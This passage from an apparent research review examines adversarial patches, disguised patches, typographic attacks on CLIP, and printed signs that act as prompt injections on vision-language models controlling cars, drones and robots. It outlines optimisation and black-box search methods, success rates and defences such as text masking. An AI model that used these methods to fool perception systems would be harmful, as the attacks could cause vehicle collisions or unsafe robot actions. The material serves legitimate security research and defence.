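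When describing the experiment, Brown and colleagues mention a softer rule, a penalty on the $L_2$ distance between patch and picture (the square root of the summed squared differences). Changing one value by 0.4 adds as much distance as changing 16 values by 0.1 each, so this rule lets the optimiser make large changes in a small area and leave the rest unchanged. A small toaster-like mark could remain visible in the middle of the cloth, whereas a strict limit on every pixel would make it faint.

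Brown and colleagues report that the disguised patches kept much of their effectiveness, but they give the results only as curves. They describe no printed test of a disguised patch and did not ask viewers what they saw in it. Doan, Xue and colleagues later compared the plain and disguised versions with their own flower patches on VGG16 in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems* (2021). The flowers worked about as well as the plain toaster patch and much better than the disguised one. The disguise therefore made a patch of a given size considerably less effective, and an attacker would need a larger patch to compensate.

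This drop in effectiveness doesn't show that the toaster features made the patch work. Keeping a patch close to tie-dye rules out most colours and shapes, including useful ones that look nothing like a toaster, so the patch would get weaker in any case. A better test would forbid only a likeness to the target and let the optimiser use anything else.

### A penalty for looking like the target

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues came close to that test in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021). They produced patches with BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Values in the generator's intermediate layers control parts and textures rather than single pixels. The attack adjusts these values using the classifier's gradient, which passes back through the pasted patch and the generator, and leaves the generator's weights unchanged.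 Because the generator has learned to draw objects, the patches usually contain describable shapes instead of static.

With simplified symbols, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = L_{attack} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV} + \lambda_2\,L_{real} + \lambda_3\,H - \lambda_4\,L_{self}$$

$L_{attack}$ is small when photographs containing the patch get the target label, averaged over photographs, positions and transformations. TV is the smoothness penalty. The other three terms create the disguise:

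- $L_{real}$ is small when a discriminator, a network that tells real photographs from generated ones, classes the patch as real.
- $H$ is the entropy of a second classifier's output for the patch alone. It is small when one class gets nearly all the probability.
- $L_{self}$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the second classifier gives the target class for the patch alone. Subtracting it rewards a patch that doesn't look like the target.

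Suppose the target is "pufferfish" and the second classifier has only three classes. With $\lambda_3=\lambda_4=1$, three possible patches score as follows, and lower totals are better:

| Output for the patch alone | $H$ | $L_{self}$ | $H-L_{self}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| crane 98%, pufferfish 1%, toaster 1% | 0.11 | 4.61 | −4.49 |
| 33% each | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| pufferfish 98%, crane 1%, toaster 1% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

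The crane scores much better than the pufferfish on the full objective. Entropy alone could not separate the two, and the last term alone would accept any meaningless pattern with a low pufferfish score. The optimisation produces the crane disguise without anyone choosing it in advance. For the second classifier, Casper and colleagues used adversarially trained networks, which gave patches that were easier to describe. This agrees with the evidence that such networks have more object-like gradients.

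### Seven methods compared

To see which parts of the method mattered, Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with seven versions of it, using patches that covered a sixteenth of the picture. One version was the full method. Five others each left out the generator, one of the three disguise terms, or all three terms. The last left out both the generator and all three terms, which makes it essentially Brown and colleagues' method. For each version, they drew target classes at random and computed patches until 250 counted as disguised. They then measured the average confidence in the target class over 100 photographs per patch.

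The version without generator or disguise terms was the least effective of the seven. In some comparisons between the other six, the version that was successfully disguised more often had the weaker attack. Changing the penalty weights shifts this balance. Confidence varied widely within each version, largely because the targets were random.

As a baseline, the researchers pasted in ordinary photographs of the target class at the same size. The average confidence in the target was 0.0024, and 0.0018 for pieces cut from the middle of the photographs. An even split over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.001. Small pictures of the target have little effect on the classification when another object fills the scene, which extends the earlier result with a picture of a toaster to many classes.

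Casper and colleagues counted a patch as disguised if the attacked network didn't label it as the target when shown the patch on its own. A meaningless pattern could pass by getting an unrelated label, and so could a patch in which people would easily see the target. They also used a network, Inception v3, to estimate how realistic the patches would look to people. They judged for themselves that the full method gave the best disguises.

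In one of the researchers' own examples, a patch with the target "pufferfish" had come to look like a crane. The crane was obvious to them, and the network classified it as one when the patch filled the picture, but they also saw the colouring and patterning of a pufferfish. They suggest that the patch's size determines which of the two the network responds to. In the attack, the patch is 56 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, so a detail that spans 8 pixels when the patch fills the picture spans only 2. If the crane depends on fine detail and the pufferfish on broad colour, shrinking the patch favours the pufferfish.

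The researchers already knew what the target was when they found it in the patch. They point out that recognising it without being told is a very different task, and that the disguise was usually much more prominent than the target.

### Bees, flies and traffic lights

Even when a patch shows a recognisable object, the network may be responding to something else in it, such as a hidden texture. Casper and colleagues tested for this by replacing the computed patch with an ordinary photograph of what the patch seemed to show. They call this a copy-and-paste attack.

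In one test, the researchers left out the disguise terms and computed patches to make the network classify pictures of bees as "fly". An ordinary pixel patch had fine patterns and no clear objects, but the generator's patches showed coloured circles. The researchers therefore chose a traffic light as a real object with coloured circles. Pasting one into a photograph changed the network's output from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

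Nobody had optimised the photograph of the traffic light, so it's very unlikely to contain a hidden pattern made for this network. Something visible in a traffic light must be enough, at least in that picture. The circles are the obvious candidate, though the test doesn't separate them from the dark casing or the bright colours. Pasting in a plain black box, and then coloured balls without a box, would help show which of these matters.

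The result also shows that visible features needn't be ones that people connect with the target. Coloured circles are easy to see and describe, but hardly anyone would call them a sign of a fly. Casper and colleagues also found associations that make more sense, such as patches for "barbershop" that had the stripes of a barber's pole. The stripes could help a viewer guess the target, even though they are not a barbershop.

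The circles seem to matter mainly when the picture already contains a bee. The researchers also made feature visualizations of "fly", which don't depend on any background photograph, and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. Similarly, adding a blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but the visualizations of African elephants were no bluer than those of Indian elephants. A patch that only has to turn a bee into a fly can omit the wings, legs and body because the bee already has them. The toaster sticker has to work in scenes with no toaster features, so it may need to contain more of them.

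Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are a proof of concept. They chose the objects by looking at the patches, tried up to ten photographs of objects for each attack, and displayed the six pictures out of 50 in which the target's confidence rose most. The tests show that such combinations exist, but not how often pasting a traffic light into a picture of a bee changes its label.

### Flowers that pass for other things

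Doan and colleagues restricted the disguise much further by searching only among flowers made by a generator, which they trained on 945 pictures of flowers from the web. The generator turns 128 numbers into a flower, and the attack adjusts only those numbers to find a flower that fools a classifier. A colour patch 128 pixels wide has 49,152 pixel values, so this search has far fewer ways to add a hidden pattern than an attack that changes the pixels directly. If a starting flower doesn't lead to a successful patch within 20 steps, the search begins again with another.

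The resulting flower patches covered 10% to 20% of the picture. Four of them, with the targets "custard apple", "artichoke", "pineapple" and "conch", each made the classifier output the target class on between 94.1% and 95.1% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Random flowers had little effect. On a sample of 1,000 images, the classifier gave any wrong label to 21.1% without a patch and 30.5% with a random flower in the corner. The chosen flowers therefore can't have succeeded just by covering the corner or because the classifier is biased towards flowers.

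These flowers may still resemble their targets. An artichoke is a flower bud, and custard apples and pineapples have rows of segments that petals could imitate. Doan and colleagues say they chose targets at random, but a flower generator may succeed more easily with these classes, and nobody asked viewers whether the flowers resembled artichokes.

Their other tests are more convincing on this point. A flower covering 20% of the picture made a face-recognition network identify other people as Barack Obama 97.3% of the time. Another flower made a CIFAR-10 classifier output "car" 90.1% of the time. It's hard to see what a flower has in common with Obama or a car. However, the "knowable noise" conjecture is about systems that recognise a wide range of things. It doesn't cover either of these networks, because the CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten labels and the face network recognises only faces.

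The flowers also still worked when printed. In phone videos that included different distances, angles and lighting, more than 90% of frames got the target label. The flowers became less effective when they covered less than about 10% of the picture. To reach nearly 100% success at half that size, the researchers had to let the attack change the generator itself, which made the patches look less natural.

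### Stop signs without the word "stop"

Attacks on road sign detectors show more directly what happens when an attack looks less like its target class. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed posters that make a detector report a sign where there is none. Their method, DiffSign, gives a text-to-image generator a description of the picture, such as a sign with a ghost painted on it. A separate part of the objective steers the picture towards the ghost and away from giveaways such as the word "STOP".

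An earlier method, which also used a text-to-image generator, often left the word in its pictures. Ma and colleagues compared it with DiffSign by pasting pictures from both into photographs and running eight detectors. The earlier method's pictures succeeded 45.8% of the time with the word and 15.3% without it, while DiffSign's succeeded 82.7% of the time without it. Looking more like the target helped the earlier method a great deal, but DiffSign did better without the word by optimising its pictures directly against a detector.

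DiffSign's patterns, printed as posters 60 cm square and filmed from up to 30 metres away, were recognised as the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames on average. The attack also transferred to two production cars whose software the researchers couldn't inspect, working in 97% of tests.

These posters still keep some features of the target. One version of the method starts from a picture of a real 5 km/h sign and replaces the digits with a drawing, such as a robot, which can leave the rest of the sign in place. The poster no longer has the digits that tell a driver what the sign means, but it may well share the target's shape and colours.

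### Patches that people overlook

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP* ("invisible adversarial patch"), tried to make the patch impossible to see. The attack starts with an unaltered square of the original photograph and chooses its position by dividing how much the network relies on each area by how easily people notice changes there. Changes are harder to notice in fur or grass than in a clear sky. The attack then makes pixels lighter or darker while keeping their hue, with a penalty for changes where the eye is sensitive.

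With "toaster" as the target and a square covering 14% of the picture, IAP succeeded on at least 99.1% of ImageNet pictures for each of four networks. Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people pairs of pictures, one original and one altered, and asked whether the left picture, the right picture, both or neither had been altered. They picked out the altered picture in 4.2% of the IAP pairs, compared with 94.5% for a standard attack that could change each pixel value in the square by up to 16 steps. All 28 had a background in machine learning and most knew about adversarial examples, so the general public would probably do no better.

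This is strong evidence that people overlook these patches. But it is weak evidence about whether visible patches look like their targets, because IAP leaves the original picture in place. Each patch is also computed for one photograph, so it is more like the panda attack than like a sticker that works in any scene.

The result bears on Brown and colleagues' idea that a patch works because it is more salient to the network than everything else. Dutta and Zhang mapped how much each area of a picture contributed to the network's answer. The peak lay outside the patch in 53.7% of pictures for ResNet-50 and in 81.3% for one transformer, which they take as a sign that the patch doesn't attract the network's attention. However, a square of this size in a random position would miss the peak about 86% of the time, so the peak fell inside the patch more often than chance predicts. The method favours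 areas that the network already relies on, so this overlap is unsurprising, and the test doesn't settle whether salience explains why patches work.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tried to make patches that look natural and also cause classifiers to predict a chosen class. Their generator alters a small piece of an image and is penalized for moving too far from the original in pixel values or in another network's features. They report success above 99.5% on six ImageNet networks when the patches covered about 8% of the image and were placed where an attention map peaked. At random positions, success ranged from 8.7% to 87.9%.

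The paper defines "target-class success", the most relevant measure here, in two ways. It is either the share of patches that a classifier labels as the target when shown the patch alone, or the share of attacked pictures that get the target label. Under the first definition, a score above 99% would mean that nearly every patch looks like its target to a network, so the patches would not be disguised. The scores more likely use the second definition, because they depend on where the patch lies in the picture.

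### Noticing a patch and recognising its target

All these methods aim to avoid suspicion, but their makers asked viewers different questions:

| Patches | What viewers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 250 people | which patches look natural | 90.0% for the flowers, 12.0% for Brown and colleagues' patches, 0.4% for LaVAN patches |
| Flowers, another 250 people | which flower pictures look natural | 97.2% for real flowers, 89.6% for generated ones |
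| IAP, 28 people | which of two pictures someone had altered | 4.2%, against 94.5% for the comparison attack |
| Conditional-GAN patches, 10 people | whether the patch blends into the scene | a patch counts as realistic if at least 8 agree; no ratings given |
| Earlier text-to-image signs | whether the picture is a normal traffic sign | 68% said yes |

Only the last question concerns the target, and it is about the earlier method that often left in the word "STOP" or the digits. Ma and colleagues used this result to argue that such pictures fail as disguises.

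Someone can notice a patch without recognising its target. A large flower on a T-shirt is obvious, but few people would think of an artichoke. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) relies on this difference when it proposes hiding patches in logos and cartoon characters on clothing, and *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) mentions patches that look like QR codes. People expect to see such things and have no reason to look for a second meaning. The 12.0% for Brown and colleagues' patches means that few people found them natural, but the patches could still have looked like toasters.

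The evidence from printed patches is also weaker than the digital success rates suggest. Casper and colleagues computed 100 new disguised patches, printed the ten with the highest confidence in digital tests, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The average confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half the digital average. The standard deviation was 0.318, so confidence was probably high for some photographs and very low for many. A typical patch from the 100 would presumably do worse than these ten.

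Dutta and Zhang report 70% success in print with a different kind of patch, which started from a picture of a sticker instead of the background. It had no target class, so any wrong label counted as a success. The 4.2% detection rate therefore doesn't apply to it. Kazoom and colleagues leave printed tests to future work. This leaves the flowers and the DiffSign posters as the best evidence that a disguised pattern can produce a chosen label in front of a real camera.

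### What disguises do to the claim of resemblance

A robust, visible attack doesn't have to look mainly like its target. The printed flowers show this, unless the faint likeness between their petals and the scales of an artichoke counts as resemblance. Resemblance isn't enough to make a patch work either, since ordinary pictures of a target usually fail to change the label.

Zhou and Firestone's conjecture is about what attacks tend to produce, however, and all these patches come from methods that deliberately push the pattern towards another appearance. Casper and colleagues' comparison gives a hint about whether patches resemble their targets without such pressure. Their version of Brown and colleagues' method had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise among the seven versions, so the network labelled its patches as the target more often than those of most other versions. This slightly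 supports the conjecture, though the labels came from a network rather than a person.

Disguised patches might pass Zhou and Firestone's test. People who would call the crane patch a crane might still pick "pufferfish" over a random label because of the colouring. A disguise changes what the patch most looks like, but may leave weaker similarities to the target class in place.

An experiment could test this by making plain and disguised patches for the same randomly chosen targets, matching them for how often they fool the classifier when printed, and showing them to people who don't know the targets. Some viewers would name what they see, and others would choose from labels that fit the patch's colours and textures. If viewers identified the targets of disguised patches no more often than chance, while the patches still fooled the classifier, then the attack wouldn't need the features that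 people recognise in ordinary patches. If viewers did better than chance however strong the disguise, the attack probably needs some features that people can also see.

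## Patches and written signs against models that combine vision and language

An attacker who wants a model to label an apple "iPod" could compute a patch or just stick a paper sign with "iPod" written on it to the apple. In 2021 such a sign was enough to fool CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions.

### How a written word becomes a visual feature

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector. To use CLIP as a classifier, a person writes down some labels, and CLIP picks the one whose vector $v$ has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's vector $u$:

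$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In a simplified example, each vector has only two numbers, one for apples and one for iPods. The label "apple" is (1, 0) and "iPod" is (0, 1). A picture of an apple might be (0.9, 0.1), with a similarity of 0.99 to "apple" and 0.11 to "iPod". If a note that reads "iPod" raises the second number to 1.2, the similarities become 0.6 and 0.8, which makes "iPod" the closer label.

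The note can raise that number because CLIP learned to read. Photographs often contain words that also appear in their captions, such as the name over a shop door, so reading probably helped CLIP match photographs to captions. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book character Spider-Man. For this neuron, the written word is one of the visual features of a spider.

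A word added to a picture remains easy to detect in CLIP's internal activity right up to the output. *Dyslexify* (2025) added wrong labels to pictures at random positions and trained a linear classifier to recover the added word from that activity. The classifier was over 99% accurate at the final layer for every CLIP model tested. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) summarises related work that traces the effect to a few specialised components in CLIP's later layers.

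### The apple labelled "iPod"

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues put wrong handwritten labels on several common objects and called this a typographic attack. In the best-known example, CLIP recognised a picture of an apple with an "iPod" note on it as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

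To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues digitally pasted text in the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then classified the pictures with a simple classifier built on CLIP's picture network. The word "trash" produced the label "waste container" on 95.4% of the pictures, and "shark" produced "great white shark" on 62.2%. Text that didn't name the target could also work. "Meow" produced "Siamese cat" on 46.5%, and a row of dollar signs produced "piggy bank" on 36.4%.

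The researchers searched for text that worked well, so a word chosen at random would probably do worse. They describe their best results, 97% success with about 7% of the pixels changed, as competitive with Brown and colleagues' patch, though on a different model. But they counted only the pixels the letters changed, and eight copies of a word spread over a much larger area. The clearer advantage of written text is that the attacker doesn't need a gradient or a computer.

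### How later models do

Newer vision-language models take a picture and a question and write an answer. Many pass the output of a picture network like CLIP's to a large language model. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested both these models and models like CLIP on 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The models had to choose between the object and the word. As a control, the researchers digitally covered the word with the note's colour, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged.

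| Model | Correct with the word covered | Correct with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, a large version from OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP gave the handwritten word as its answer about two times in three. Both LLaVA models use CLIP's image encoder, yet the larger one was right 85% of the time. The encoder's output must therefore still contain enough information to identify the object, and the larger language model makes better use of it. Larger models don't always do better, though, as the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion one.

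Added writing misleads models more often on questions that require judgement than on questions that ask them to name an object. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to choose a plausible wrong answer for each picture and a suitable surface to write it on, such as a wall or a T-shirt. An image generator then added the writing. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 0.2% to 7.8% on questions about which object a picture shows, from 6.6% to 39.0% on common-sense questions, and from 47.1% to 73.4% on questions about driving scenes. Most of the errors on driving scenes would therefore have occurred without the attack. Cao and colleagues also printed some of the writing and photographed it in real scenes, but they show only four examples and give no success rate.

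Newer models are still vulnerable. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested whether several models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, could tell real pictures from generated ones. Text overlaid on the pictures caused errors in every family of models. Meaningful text caused more errors than random text of the same length and style, so the models were responding to the text's meaning and not just to part of the picture being covered. The paper added the text digitally, and its task is harder than telling an apple from an iPod, so these results can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 96.8%.

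### Signs that redirect a robot car

Text in a picture can also act as an instruction, as *QuISE* (2026) points out in its review of earlier attacks. That matters more when a model's answer controls a machine. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, computed signs for models that choose the next action of a car or drone. They had no access to the weights and could see only the models' answers, so they looked for the sign $\pi$ that gave the wanted answer on the most pictures:

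$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i\big]$$

Here $g$ pastes the sign into picture $I_i$, $p$ is the model's standing instructions, $f$ is its answer and $y_i$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. As in expectation over transformation, one sign has to work in many views, but without a gradient the attacker has to search by trial and error:

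1. A second language model suggests short phrases, and the attacker tries each on the target model. The results go back to the language model, which suggests more, until there are about ten.
2. The attacker tries random combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps the most successful and draws the next combinations mostly from similar ones.

Written signs, like patches, worked better on new pictures when they were optimised over many pictures. In a simulated drone landing, signs made for a single picture misdirected GPT-4o 84% of the time on that picture but 48% of the time on new ones. A sign optimised over many pictures succeeded about 71% of the time on new ones.

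For the physical test, the researchers printed the signs and used a small robot car with a camera. A second robot car blocked its way, so the right command was to stop, and the sign was meant to make the model tell the car to go on. They varied the position of the car in front, the lighting and the position of the sign, but don't report success by distance or angle. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's command:

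| Model | No sign | Sign on the other car | Sign at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The photographs without an attack also left out the objects that held the signs, so there was no control with a blank sign or irrelevant text. Still, a blank sheet is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 80 points. In one answer, GPT-4o mentioned the other car and the risk of a collision, then gave the sign as its reason for going on. The sign changed the model's conclusion even though the model had recognised the scene.

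In a flight simulator, a sign on an unsafe roof diverted a drone in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the safe roof. The sign worked even though the drone's altitude and angle kept changing as it approached, but the researchers replayed the same flight path in every run.

### Distance, angle and defences

Printed words seem to tolerate oblique views well. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested printed text from 1 to 5 metres and at angles of up to 60 degrees. It reports that overall success was above 80% for every model and that angle had little effect, but that longer distances required larger text. In *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tested models for wearable devices, dim light and a 45-degree view reduced success only moderately.

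Written words, like patches, lose detail with distance. In the earlier camera example, a letter 5 cm tall is 50 pixels tall at 1 metre and 10 pixels tall at 5 metres. But the model has probably learned to read from photographs of text at many sizes and angles, and much of a written word's robustness comes from that training. The attacker therefore doesn't have to optimise the letter shapes for changes of distance and angle, as was done for the toaster sticker.

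Text is easy to find in a picture, which helps a defender. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 written attacks on a sorting robot in three physical layouts. Masking all text before the picture reached the model was 100% effective. A warning in the model's instructions was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model.

Masking text can hide words that a robot needs to read. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o that ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint, but refused a harmless task because of words in a nearby artwork. These are only two cases, but they show why a defence has to separate relevant from irrelevant text. Burbano and colleagues similarly argue that a car that ignored all writing couldn't follow a road worker's sign.

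### Optimised patches without words

Burbano and colleagues also computed an ordinary patch for the drone-landing task. With white-box access to LLaVA 1.6, they optimised the patch's pixels over many pictures to make the model choose the wrong roof. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40%. They tested the patches only digitally and describe no recognisable features in them.

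They suggest that the small patch had too little influence on the whole scene, and that LLaVA's step-by-step reasoning made it harder to force a final answer. Either could be true, but the comparison with signs is weak because the sign attacks targeted GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, not LLaVA. A different training objective might also have produced a better patch.

Patches have done more damage to vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a spoken or written task directly into robot movements. In Xu, Koh and colleagues' *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the patch pushes the model's internal representation of the picture away from both its normal value and the representation of the instruction. This substantially increased task failures in LIBERO, a robot simulator. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises one patch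 over random placements so that it disturbs the robot's actions in many scenes.

Wang, Han and colleagues computed a patch from only the first part of a robot's movement and left it unchanged for the rest (*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, 2026). The patch reduced task success in simulation and on real robots. It made the model lose track of the objects in its task and made the robot's path more curved. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the attacker uses the same physical patch each time and chooses which object to disrupt by placing the patch on or near it.

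None of these attacks has a target class that the patch could resemble. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) targets a chosen robot action instead, and uses an image generator to make the patch look natural. It's hard to say what a patch would show if it "looked like" moving an arm to the left. An arrow might suggest it, but an arrow is a symbol with a learned meaning, much like a word. These patches are therefore no evidence against the idea that robust attacks on classifiers come to look like their targets.

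### Naming a target without resembling it

Anyone who reads English can tell the target from the note on the apple, but the note looks like a piece of paper, not an iPod. A photograph of an iPod would look like the target without containing its name. An attack can therefore include a readable name for its target, resemble the target, do both or do neither.

The usual tests on viewers would confuse reading a word with seeing a resemblance. Someone who saw a note with "iPod" written on it and had to choose between "iPod" and a random label would almost certainly choose "iPod". Without labels to choose from, a viewer might still say "iPod" after reading the word. To measure resemblance, a researcher would have to ask what object the pattern looks like, or show it to people who can't read the script.

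Legibility also depends on the reader. Burbano and colleagues redirected GPT-4o in a driving task with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. A passer-by who knew only English would recognise the Chinese sign as a sign but could not read the instruction on it. In 2021, by contrast, Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

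An optimised patch could also contain readable text. When Goh and colleagues computed a picture to activate one of CLIP's neurons, the word "Imbewu" appeared in it, though they hadn't asked for text. They later learned that it was the title of a South African television drama. A patch computed on a model that responds to written words might spell out part of its target's name, since letters can raise the target's score as well as shapes and colours. Viewers might then identify the target correctly even if the patch didn't look like it.
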